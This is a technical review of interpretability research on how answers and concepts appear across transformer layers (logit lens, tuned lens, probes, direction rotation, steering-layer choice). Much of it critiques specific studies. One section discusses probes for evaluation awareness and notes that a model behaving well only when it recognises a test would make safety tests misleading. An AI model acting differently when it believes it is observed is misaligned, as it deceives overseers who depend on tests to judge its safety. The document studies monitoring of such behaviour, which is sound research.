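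Yang and colleagues removed attention heads and showed that different parts of the network produce the two phases. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads match earlier occurrences of similar text and copy what came next, which in these prompts is the answer to an example. The researchers removed the 10% of heads that best fitted each description.

| Heads removed | Task accuracy | Main effect on hidden states |
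| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.6% | |
| Random heads | 79.1% | almost none |
| Previous-token heads | 33.1% | separability falls |
| Induction heads | 2.5% | alignment falls, separability mostly survives |

This is good causal evidence that separability and alignment are distinct. But 2.5% accuracy is far below chance, so without induction heads the model must have mostly stopped giving any of the allowed answers. The alignment in these experiments therefore depends heavily on copying answers from the prompt, and ordinary text doesn't contain such answers.

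### What the logit lens misses

The logit lens can test for alignment in prompts without examples. It has its own biases, though, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, traced to what it leaves out. Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the model's final scores are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)$$

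where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, and Norm is the final rescaling step. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every text, the model can rely on that vector, and leaving it out distorts the scores for every text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits.

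Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The offset approximates the average of the missing sum. The matrix corrects for later layers representing the same information along different directions. Both are trained on ordinary text to reproduce the model's final predictions, so the method needs no labels. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. But *LatentLens* (2026) tried it on the image tokens of four vision-language models and found a gain of 1.8 percentage points in one and a loss in the other three.

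Lens accuracy also counts only the top-scoring token. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model always ranks the same answer first, but the second answer's score reveals exactly which one is right. Similarly, a comma might outscore every weekday at some layer while the right weekday outscores the other six. Lens accuracy would then be zero, although the lens scores contain the answer.

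### Five kinds of answer in Gemma-2-2B

Billa made lens accuracy the main part of a diagnostic called the Linear Accessibility Profile, which gives three numbers for each layer. The first, $A_{\text{lin}}$, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct token first, out of about 256,000 in Gemma's vocabulary. The second measures how much better a trained network does. The network $f_\theta$ has one hidden layer of 512 units and learns a correction to the hidden state, which then goes through the same unembedding:

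$$\hat{h}_\ell = h_\ell + f_\theta(h_\ell), \qquad \Delta(\ell) = A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell) - A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$$

Here $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is the accuracy with the correction, which Billa treats as an upper bound on what the layer contains. The third number, $\lambda$, is how much the model's output scores change per unit of random disturbance to the hidden state.

Billa applied this method to five kinds of prompts, with 348 to 831 of each. Lens accuracy was zero through layer 15 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The table also shows the layers at which the network first passed 50% accuracy and the lens first passed 10%.

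| Kind of prompt | Peak lens accuracy | Peak network accuracy | Network above 50% | Lens above 10% | Gap in layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,") | 71% | 95% | layer 1 | layer 19 | 18 |
| Geography ("Paris is the capital of") | 28% | 100% | layer 7 | layer 22 | 15 |
| Arithmetic ("2 + 5 = ") | 69% | 90% | layer 11 | layer 21 | 10 |
| Word transformation ("The opposite of hot is") | 51% | 65% | layer 19 | layer 18 | −1 |
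| Analogy ("hot is to cold as big is to") | 45% | 63% | layer 20 | layer 17 | −3 |

The layer-by-layer figures for arithmetic show how abruptly alignment can happen.

| Layer | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lens accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 26% | 55% | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Network accuracy | 88% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 85% |
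| Sensitivity λ | 1,038 | 958 | 880 | 807 | 699 | 583 | 415 | 1,469 |

At layer 20, the trained network can already recover nine in ten answers, while the lens recovers almost none. By layer 23, the lens recovers more than two thirds, but the network's accuracy has hardly changed. Layers 21 to 23 therefore make the answer available to the unembedding without making it more available to a trained network.

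Billa treats a high λ as a sign that steering will have unpredictable effects. But λ would tend to fall with depth anyway. Hidden states usually get longer in later layers, and the final rescaling divides by their length, so a disturbance of fixed size has less effect.

The decline at layer 25 is suspicious. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output by definition, because no later layer adds anything. Lens accuracy there should equal the model's accuracy on these prompts, but it was 57% and the model's was 66%. The discrepancy was much worse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where lens accuracy on geography dropped to 0.2% at the last layer. Billa attributes this to a mismatch in the rescaling step, but that step was trained on exactly these hidden states. More likely, the code rescaled the last hidden state twice or stopped one layer early. Either way, the drop is poor evidence that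 the model loses alignment at the end.

### Is the gap nonlinear?

Billa calls the distance between where the trained network detects the answer and where the lens does a "crystallization gap" and interprets it as nonlinear encoding, meaning that the answer is present in the middle layers but no linear rule can read it. Two other explanations fit the same results. The answer could lie along directions that a linear probe could find but the unembedding doesn't use. Or the trained network might be working out the answer itself, before the model has done so.

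The accuracy of a logistic-regression probe is probably weak evidence for misalignment over nonlinear encoding. The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer for all five kinds of prompt, but it seems to have had a far easier task. For each kind of prompt, Billa chose one target answer for the steering experiments, such as "November", and the probe apparently only had to tell prompts with that answer from the rest. Just 10 of the 433 sequences had the answer "November", so always answering "no" would be 98% accurate. Doing the same would be 90% accurate for geography, 88% for arithmetic and 99% for the other two.

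The probe could also use a shortcut on the arithmetic task. The target was "9", and Billa removed the non-target prompts that had a 9 among their operands, so any remaining prompt with a 9 was a target. The probe's 93% can't be compared with the network's accuracy at choosing one token out of 256,000, so it doesn't show whether the encoding is linear.

The tuned lens gives better evidence because it applies only a matrix and an offset before the unembedding, so it can't read anything encoded purely nonlinearly. Billa found that it detected answers 2 to 5 layers earlier than the logit lens. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy on geography was 70%, compared with 26% for the logit lens. At least part of the gap is therefore linear. The rest could be too, since the tuned lens is trained on general text, while Billa's network was trained on the correct answers to prompts of the same kind.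 A direct test would replace the network with a matrix trained on the same prompts. If the matrix did as well, the answers would be linearly readable but not aligned with the output.

The trained network might also be computing answers itself. It scored above 50% on sequences at layer 1, where attention has probably done little more than bring "Wednesday" to the final comma. The network could have learned from its training prompts that Thursday comes next. On geography it scored 100%, although the model got only 60% of those prompts right. Billa didn't train the network on shuffled answers as a control.

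*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why such a control matters. Nadaf trained a similar network to name an object's colour from the hidden states of six models. The right colour was among the network's top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but a network trained on shuffled colours did at least as well in every model (88–99%), because there are only a few common colours.

There is no gap to explain for word transformation and analogy. Their published network accuracy peaks at 65% and 63%, and neither reached 50% before layer 19, although Billa writes that all five kinds of prompt exceeded 70% at layer 15.

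### Does alignment predict steering?

Billa claims that lens accuracy predicts where steering works. For the steering direction, Billa used the difference in means between prompts with the target answer and the rest, then added it to the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the target rose. Across Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and this rise was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the kind of prompt.

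Depth could explain much of the correlation, since both quantities are near zero in early layers and rise late. Controlling for layer number reduced the pooled correlation from 0.78 to 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer statistically significant. Even 0.51 may be too high, because the control removes only a straight-line trend. Both curves are flat and then jump, and the jump remains in both. Billa also shuffled the steering effects among layers 10,000 times and never matched the original correlation, but shuffling destroys the depth trend too, so this test can't rule out depth as the cause.

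A comparison with a fixed layer is more informative. The table gives the rise in the target's probability at the layer each rule selects.

| Kind of prompt | Best of all layers | Highest lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Highest probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transformation | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
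| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the steering layer by lens accuracy works very well, but so does always steering one layer before the last, except for geography. The rows for word transformation and analogy are unreliable because their directions came from only four and three target prompts, respectively. The lens column leaves out the last layer. When Billa included it, the rule still worked well for four of the five, but for geography it led to layer 25, which gave 0.1% of the best effect. That failure therefore comes from the same doubtful last-layer readings. The tuned lens was a worse guide. It identified the best layer for geography, but its choice for analogy achieved 8% of the best effect, and its choice for arithmetic slightly lowered the target's probability.

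Billa built 25 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with similar prompts and balanced classes, to predict which concepts can be steered. In five models, peak lens accuracy and the largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 across the 23 or 24 pairs usable in each model. In Gemma-2-2B, continents had a peak lens accuracy of 41% and a steering effect of 0.20, while both were zero for "ancient" and "modern".

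Many pairs resemble that second one, and they inflate the correlation. If a model never writes either word after the prompt, lens accuracy is zero and steering starts from a probability near zero. Among pairs with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, where 9 and 12 pairs remained. "Even" and "odd" were an exception, because lens accuracy reached 27% but steering had almost no effect. When Billa applied the unembedding to the steering direction, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than the target.

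Both quantities also concern one token at a time. Lens accuracy measures whether the answer token ranks first, and the steering effect is the change in that token's probability. Billa also tested a behaviour that takes many tokens, refusing harmful requests, in a small Llama model. That test measured how well refusal separated at each layer, not how well it aligned with any word. Separability correlated with steering at 0.95 across the eight layers tested, which is evidence for separability as a predictor rather than for vocabulary alignment.

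### Steering without alignment

Billa explains the link by proposing that the model's output responds roughly linearly to an added direction, so steering works if the unembedding maps that direction to the target token. This is reasonable near the last layer. A direction added in an earlier layer still passes through many nonlinear layers, which can turn a direction that resembles no token into one that does.

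In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls, in which a model writes the name of a program for software to run. They averaged the hidden states of two or three requests per tool and used the difference between two tools' averages as a direction to steer the model from one tool to the other. They then removed each direction's component along the tool names' unembedding vectors, rescaled the rest to the original length, and steered again. In three models, 92–100% of the switches still worked at the middle layers where the original direction had its largest advantage over a direction built from the tool names alone. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 tool pairs still switched.

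The last-layer result is almost guaranteed because only the unembedding comes after that layer. The middle-layer result is more informative because the direction influenced the choice of tool through later layers, without already pointing at the tool's name. Still, Wu and colleagues' steering worked best overall at the last layer, in line with Billa's results.

Last-layer steering changes the scores for only one token, so it can't switch a model to get_news when the request calls for get_weather. Both names begin with the token "get", and the model then completes the name from the unedited prompt. None of the eight main models made such a switch.

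Nadaf makes the stronger claim that steering can succeed even when the logit lens can't recover the answer from any layer's hidden state. Nadaf derived the directions by comparing prompts with and without solved examples, so they represent a task, such as "give the capital", rather than a particular answer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the right answer was almost never among the lens's top ten tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but lens accuracy never exceeded 6%.

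The comparison is flawed because Nadaf counted steering as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while lens accuracy was measured only on the first. This mismatch could account for much of the gap between the steered model, which named the right capital 88% of the time, and the lens, whose accuracy for capitals still peaked at 8% after steering. At the last layer the lens gives the model's actual scores for the next token, so its accuracy should otherwise have been far higher.

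Nadaf also tried a version of the tuned lens that could only stretch and shift each coordinate separately. It resolved only one of 14 such cases, and Nadaf concluded that the information wasn't merely represented along different directions. That doesn't follow, because aligning a direction requires rotating the hidden state, which this version couldn't do.

Another of Nadaf's results is more convincing. For tasks such as forming the past tense, steering was more than 90% accurate, yet applying the unembedding to the direction itself gave unrelated word fragments. This suggests that a direction can make the model perform a task without resembling the answer.

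### Properties the next token does not need

Harmfulness, unlike "Thursday", has no token that the model would normally write to express it. Such a property can still align with the output vocabulary if it changes which words come next, as when a harmful request makes the opening words of a refusal more likely. Otherwise, there is no particular reason to expect the last layers to align it with any token.

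Training also puts little pressure on late layers to erase leftover information. Adding a direction $v$ to the last hidden state changes the score of token $t$ by about $v \cdot u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. If every plausible token's score changes by the same amount, the prediction stays almost the same. Leftover information therefore increases the loss only if it changes the relative scores of plausible tokens.

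*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses this geometry to study models that classify a recording as one of four emotions. The differences between the four answer tokens span only three dimensions. The thousands of remaining dimensions can't directly affect which token scores highest, but some directions within them also contained information about the speaker's emotion that generalised to new speakers.

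The most direct evidence of late fading comes from Yang and colleagues. In most layers after alignment began, the directions that persisted from one layer to the next were related to the answers. In the final layers, these directions weakened, unrelated ones returned, and lens accuracy dropped slightly, even though the answer was the next token to be predicted. But their method tracks which directions account for most of the variance, and a property can account for less of the variance and still be easy to separate. Cheng and colleagues found that linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity stayed accurate up to the last layer.

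Sometimes even information needed to predict the next token remains unaligned with the output vocabulary at the final layer. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested sentences like "Mary promised John to leave", in which Mary, the subject of the main verb, is also the one who leaves. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe was 100% accurate, but the model's own unembedding and its behaviour were both only 79% accurate. The paper argues that the limits of probes can't explain this gap, because the unembedding isn't a trained probe. However, the 100% figure does come from a trained probe, so it needs the usual controls.

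Misalignment can also lie in the unembedding. *Learning to Read Out* applied Pythia-1B's unembedding from the end of training to hidden states from early in training. In one test, this raised accuracy at matching verbs to singular or plural subjects from 80% to 92.5% without changing the hidden states.

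## How the direction turns between layers, and which layer to probe

Late layers can turn a property's direction towards the output vocabulary, but directions also turn at other depths. A layer sweep doesn't show this turning because it fits a new probe at every layer. The probe scores may stay close to 1 from layer 10 to layer 20 while the direction at layer 20 has little in common with the one at layer 10. A probe trained at layer 10 could fail at layer 20, even though the property is just as easy to read there.

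### How a direction turns

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the difference between the class averages, $\delta_\ell$, changes by addition. The cosine between the differences at two layers shows how far the direction has turned:

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + \Delta_\ell, \qquad c(\ell, m) = \frac{\delta_\ell \cdot \delta_m}{\lVert \delta_\ell \rVert \, \lVert \delta_m \rVert}$$

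Here $\Delta_\ell$ is the average of what the next layer adds for one class minus the average for the other. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose every layer adds a difference between the classes that is as long as the first one and perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The cosine between the total difference and the starting direction falls to 1/√2 = 0.71 after one layer and 1/√9 = 0.33 after eight. But the original difference is still fully present, so the starting direction keeps separating the classes unless later layers also add noise along it. A probe trained at the starting layer is at greater risk from later layers canceling the original difference.

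In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness, from two million machine-written stories. At block 10 of Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward output removed about a tenth of a typical pair's difference, but from block 22 on it added to the difference. At layer 18, the accumulated attention contribution and the accumulated feed-forward contribution pointed in broadly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.7. A probe in these layers finds the difference that remains after the two partly cancel, so a modest change in either can change its direction substantially.

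How well an earlier layer's direction separates the classes at a later layer depends on its cosine with the later layer's difference in means. Suppose the later layer has a d′ of 5 along its own difference in means and the same spread in every direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 to that difference has a d′ of 2.5 and an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC falls to 0.84 at a cosine of 0.285 and to 0.58 at a cosine of 0.06. The probe's threshold may fail even while the direction still separates the classes, because the mean of the hidden states also moves between layers.

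### How much of the turning is noise

Two estimates of a direction differ by chance even if they come from the same layer. To measure this, researchers split the texts in half, compute the direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two as the noise floor. A cosine between layers is evidence of turning only if it falls clearly below that floor.

The floor depends on the amount of data. An average over $n$ texts has a random error with a squared length of about $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma / n$. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they make both differences longer without making them more alike. With $n$ texts per class in each half, this gives

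$$\text{noise floor} \approx \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2 + 2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma / n} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n}, \qquad c = \frac{2}{S^2}$$

where $S$ is the normalised centroid distance. Matching the texts in pairs lowers $c$, because whatever the two texts share cancels.

Scherbakov and colleagues' measurements mostly follow this curve. With 8 stories on each side, two independent directions had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. That implies a $c$ between 9 and 12.5, which predicts 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories, the same range they measured. With 500 stories, they measured 0.994, a little higher than the predicted 0.98.

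Classifying stories took far less data than estimating the direction accurately. The 8-story directions had a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on held-out stories, although more than half of their squared length was noise. A direction can therefore work well as a probe but be too noisy to measure how far the property's direction turns between layers.

### Rotation in 29 models

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured rotation for 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and urgency, in 29 base models. He used about 250 pairs of passages per concept and took the directions from the last token. Henry cut each concept's separation curve at the low points between its peaks and called the segments concept allocation zones. The zones cover the whole network, with an average of 2.2 per concept and model. A geometric evolution map lists the difference-in-means direction at every layer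 of one zone.

The absolute cosine between the directions at the start and end of a zone averaged 0.285 over 493 concept-model pairs. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them and below 0.1 in 15.4%. The noise floor in seven of the models averaged 0.970.

As Henry notes, this comparison makes the rotation look somewhat more certain than it is, because he measured the floor at the peak layer, where the estimates are best, and the direction at the start of a zone is noisier. For noise alone to produce a cosine of 0.285, two independent estimates at the start would need a cosine of only about 0.08 with each other. Agreement that low is implausible halfway up a network, but less so at the first layer, where 493 of the 1,091 zones start and attention has had only one chance to bring information from the passage to the last token. So most of the rotation is probably real, but its average size is uncertain.

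The 0.285 also depends on where the zones begin and end, since the direction has more layers in which to turn in a longer zone. The sharpest turn between neighbouring layers is a better measure because it hardly depends on a zone's length. On average, it corresponded to a cosine of 0.62.

Henry calls the direction at a zone's last layer "settled" and compares it with the direction one layer later. The 1,091 cosines between these directions averaged 0.906, but 45% of them equal 1 by construction. The last zone of every concept ends at the model's final layer, where there is no later layer, so the direction is compared with itself. The other 598 cosines averaged 0.828, which corresponds to an angle of 34 degrees. Within zones, the average turn per layer corresponds to about 45 degrees. The direction therefore still turns at the end of a zone, but more slowly than within it.

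The Gemma-2-2B results show why the noise floor needs checking for each model. Gemma-2-2B's floor was only 0.760, and Henry's companion study estimates that the model needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for equally stable directions. When that study removed the estimated direction, held-out AUROC stayed at 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B but fell from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2. By the theorem behind LEACE, removing the exact difference in means would have left linear probes at chance, so the direction estimated for Gemma-2-2B must have missed much of the true one.

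An independent study, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), found a similar rate of turning. It built directions for risk-taking in nine ways in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all four models, the absolute cosine between directions was about 0.5 when they were two layers apart and fell nearly to the level of random directions when they were eight layers apart.

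If each turn is independent of the ones before, cosines multiply from layer to layer. A cosine of 0.5 over two layers then implies about 0.71 over one layer and 0.06 over eight. Henry's per-layer averages for the base versions of two of these models are close to 0.71, at 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B. This agreement is reassuring because the two studies used different texts and concepts. Noise may still explain part of the fall in cosine in Kocielnik and colleagues' data, since a comparison with random directions doesn't show how well two estimates at the same layer would agree.

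One of the nine directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 with itself at layers 14 to 16 apart. It came from hidden states averaged over the model's own responses, whereas most of the others came from the last token of the prompt. Averaging over many tokens may give a steadier direction, but this is only a guess because the texts also differed.

Rotation also affects how researchers should compare two properties. Kocielnik and colleagues took the cosine between the two properties' directions at each layer and then averaged the cosines. Averaging each property's direction over the layers first, and then taking a single cosine, changed their results by a factor of about eight, because each property's directions at different layers were nearly perpendicular.

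### Is it better to probe after the direction settles?

Henry originally advised taking a probe from the layer just after a zone instead of from the separation peak, where the direction is still turning. He tested this with ablation, removing the settled direction at the layer after each zone in one run and the direction at each zone's peak in the other. He measured how well the classes still separated at the model's final layer. Removing the settled directions left less separation than removing the peak directions in 341 of the 493 combinations, or 69%.

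This comparison favours later layers regardless of what the direction does, because a later ablation leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild what it lost. Henry therefore ran a control that removed directions at other layers of similar depth, one for each zone. In this control, the layers after the zones did better in only 263 of 493 combinations (53%), which is no better than chance (p = 0.46). The control is imperfect because no layers lie beyond the last zone, so in 453 of the combinations at least one control layer had to come from inside a zone. Even so, depth is the simplest explanation for the original advantage.

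The first version of Henry's paper on concept allocation zones reported the opposite, that the settled layers beat layers of matched depth by 32.5 percentage points. However, that control removed one direction in total, while the main run removed one per zone. Henry withdrew the claim in the second version, along with claims that the result depended on the type of attention and on model size. He also withdrew the idea that the low points between peaks in separation mark abrupt transitions between two ways of representing a concept, because the places where separation dips and the places where the direction turns match no better than chance. The zones are therefore a convenient way to divide up the depth, but there is no good evidence that they are units of the model's processing.

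One independent researcher did all of this work. His companion papers reuse the same measurements, so their agreement isn't replication. He is unusually open about errors. For example, he reports that about 72% of the pairs for one concept originally had their labels reversed, which he corrected before producing the current figures.

Ablation is also an indirect way to judge a probe. Henry compared classification directly in six models and found no clear difference between the two layers. For difference-in-means directions, the average AUROC differed by 0.0055, with a confidence interval that included zero. The fitting method mattered more. At the same layer, logistic regression averaged 0.998 on held-out passages, compared with 0.965 for the difference in means. More than three quarters of this gap came from 22 of the 102 combinations, in which the difference in means scored below 0.95.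 Anyone who has labels and wants a better probe for these concepts is likely to gain more from changing the fitting method than from moving the probe past a turn.

### Choosing a layer

Many properties can be probed at a wide range of layers. In Nabi's comparison of maths and trivia questions, for example, the probe's AUROC was already about 0.994 in the first layers and stayed high through all 28. When AUROC stays high across layers like this, any of them is a reasonable choice, as long as the probe runs at the layer where it was trained.

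The layer should still be chosen on different texts from the final test, so that a layer that scores well by chance doesn't inflate the result. Henry checked how much this matters by choosing layers on one half of his pairs and doing everything else on the other half. The layer after the zone beat the peak in 83.6% of cases, compared with 84.3% when he used the same half for both. The two halves gave the same layer only 55% of the time, so the exact layer number wasn't reproducible, but it also made little difference.

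Token position can matter more, and the best tokens depend on the layer. Scherbakov and colleagues compared the signal-to-noise ratio of their directions on different kinds of token in Qwen3-8B. In the token vectors that enter the first layer, content words, such as nouns and verbs, had the highest ratio. From block 7 onwards, punctuation had the highest ratio, followed by function words, such as "the", and then content words. At block 22, their ratios were 2.16, 1.90 and 1.64.

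This fits with attention collecting information at punctuation, as Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment. The projection at a token also depended less on the token itself in later layers. Its correlation with whether the current word suggested one concept or its opposite fell from 0.36 near the first block to 0.075 at the output. At block 22, its correlation with the preceding words was 0.44. A probe on averaged tokens therefore mostly detects words in an early layer and draws more on context in a middle layer.

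Measured over all tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio was highest at layer 23 of 36 in Qwen3-8B (a normalised depth of 0.64), layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.47) and layer 24 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (0.57). The measurements used stories about fairly abstract opposites, and properties tied to particular words could well peak earlier.

Another option is to combine several layers. To search for their concepts in real text, Scherbakov and colleagues projected hidden states at each middle layer onto that layer's own direction, then summarised the scores across layers. This order matters because the directions turn between layers, so a single direction averaged over them might fit none of them well.

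Combining layers brings only a small gain if their errors are similar. Suppose $m$ layers have the same d′, and the noise in their scores has a correlation of $\rho$ between any two layers. The d′ of the average score is then

$$d'_{\text{avg}} = d' \sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

Combining five layers raises d′ by 4% if their correlation is 0.9 and by 29% if it is 0.5. The smaller gain is more realistic for neighbouring layers, because they share most of their residual stream. The main benefit of combining layers is probably protection against choosing a bad one. Henry recommends keeping the directions from all of a concept's zones, but gives no rule for turning them into a single score.

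### Evaluation awareness

Layer and token position matter a great deal for probes of evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make safety tests misleading. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

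They computed each layer's direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair had the same task but different framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested how well each direction separated 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 100 prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT. They used the last token and repeated the test ten times with new samples of prompts.

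Every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7. Heidari and colleagues chose that layer using the test prompts, so the result shows that a suitable layer exists, but not that it could be found without labelled test prompts. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5, so the probe tended to rank the real users' prompts as more test-like than the benchmark's. For the other five models, the paper's appendices give inconsistent depths for the strongest signal, early-to-middle in one and middle-to-late in another.

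The sixth model, Nvidia's Nemotron3-49B, was the exception. Its AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance at all later ones. A researcher who followed the usual advice to probe a middle layer would have concluded that the model didn't represent the distinction. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens, the two groups did separate from the middle layers onwards, but in reverse order, with an AUROC of about 0.3.

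An AUROC of 0.3 is as informative as 0.7 if you know that the sign is reversed, but here nobody could have known that in advance. The researchers had set the classification threshold using two other benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The orientation that worked on these gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. A monitor calibrated this way would have flagged ordinary conversations and failed to flag MASK prompts.

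Heidari and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have spread the signal over more tokens. The probe may instead be responding to style. MASK prompts differ from real users' messages in topic, length and tone, and a direction built from matched pairs can still overlap with those differences. A signal that is strong in the first few layers and then vanishes seems more likely to reflect wording than a judgement about being tested, though the study's evidence isn't enough to decide between them.

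The random-direction control only partly addresses this worry. AUROC for random directions averaged about 0.5, but it would for any two sets of prompts, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs sum to 1. The spread around 0.5 is more informative, and the paper describes it as narrow. An arbitrary direction is therefore unlikely to do as well as the probe, but a direction related to style might.

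Sixteen pairs is also a small sample. If evaluation framing were as noisy as a typical concept in Scherbakov and colleagues' stories, two independent sets of 16 pairs would give directions with a cosine of only about 0.6. Closely matched prompts should give a higher cosine, but some of the variation between layers may still be noise.

The probe's scores also correlated only weakly with how much test awareness the models' responses showed. Heidari and colleagues generated three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses got the lowest rating, zero. Across all layers and models, the rank correlation between probe score and rating never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was below that of random directions. This is weak evidence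 against the probe, because every prompt came from a benchmark and almost every rating was zero, so there was little variation to predict.

For the two Olmo models, the researchers also followed the direction through training. The directions after the first stage of chat training and the two later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other. Their cosines with the base model's direction were much lower, at 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion one. All stages used the same 16 pairs and so share much of their sampling error, which helps explain why the cosines between stages were so close to 1. Together with the turn that Nabi found after reinforcement learning, these results suggest that only some kinds of further training leave a probe's direction almost unchanged.

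### Why the best layer in training may transfer badly

A probe's training score rewards anything that separates the training texts, including cues that won't be there later. Suppose that, at some layer, the classes are $a$ apart along a direction for the property itself and $b$ apart along a perpendicular direction for a cue, such as a more formal style. If the spread is 1 in every direction, the best direction for the training texts is proportional to $(a, b)$. Its d′ is then

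$$d'_{\text{train}} = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}, \qquad d'_{\text{cue absent}} = \frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}, \qquad d'_{\text{cue reversed}} = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

where a negative value means that the probe ranks the classes the wrong way round. The table compares an early layer, where the cue is strong, with a middle layer, where the property is.

| | Early layer ($a$ = 1, $b$ = 3) | Middle layer ($a$ = 2, $b$ = 1) |
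| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC on texts like the training texts | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| AUROC if the cue is absent | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| AUROC if the cue is reversed | 0.04 | 0.83 |

If we chose the layer that scores best on held-out texts from the same source, we would pick the early layer, which does much worse on new data. The reversed case would also produce a sign change like the one Heidari and colleagues saw in Nemotron3-49B, although their results don't show which cue, if any, caused it.

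In Poulis and colleagues' results for truth, negation acts like the reversed cue. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones in early layers but not in middle layers.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested transfer more broadly by leaving one group of stories out of training at a time. Median AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999 for a held-out language, at least 0.999 for a held-out genre, and 0.993 to 0.998 for a held-out generating model. But all the stories came from the same pipeline, with similar instructions and matched plots, so cues from the pipeline could have transferred along with the concepts.

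Their search through real conversations and web pages is a harder test. For each side of each pair, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from a sample of 128,000 and had another language model check them. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in each of three models, and about 99% had 16 or more. This shows that the directions can be used to find real examples, but the test doesn't measure how many they miss or how well they would sort ordinary texts.

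Someone with several datasets can choose the layer by how well it transfers. They can train on all but one dataset, score every layer on the one left out, repeat this for each dataset, and pick the layer with the best average or worst-case score. The sign and threshold should come only from the training datasets, because choosing them on the left-out dataset would hide the failure that occurred in Nemotron3-49B.

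## Which layer to steer

A layer where probes work very well can still be useless for steering. A probe's score depends on what the layers below have written into the hidden state, while steering also depends on what the layers above do with it. Researchers often choose a steering layer by probe accuracy anyway, because fitting a probe takes far less compute than generating and grading text at every layer. Studies from 2026 have reached different conclusions about how much this shortcut hurts steering.

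### What steering needs from a layer

Suppose we add $\alpha v$ to the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $s$ is a score that the model computes later, such as the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible". For a small push, the change in the score is

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\, v \cdot g_\ell, \qquad g_\ell = \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The gradient $g_\ell$ measures how strongly the score responds to each coordinate of the hidden state, and this response depends on the later layers. The separation between the classes doesn't appear in the formula. Two layers can have the same d′ along $v$, but if $v$ is nearly perpendicular to $g_\ell$ at one of them, a small push along $v$ at that layer barely changes the score.

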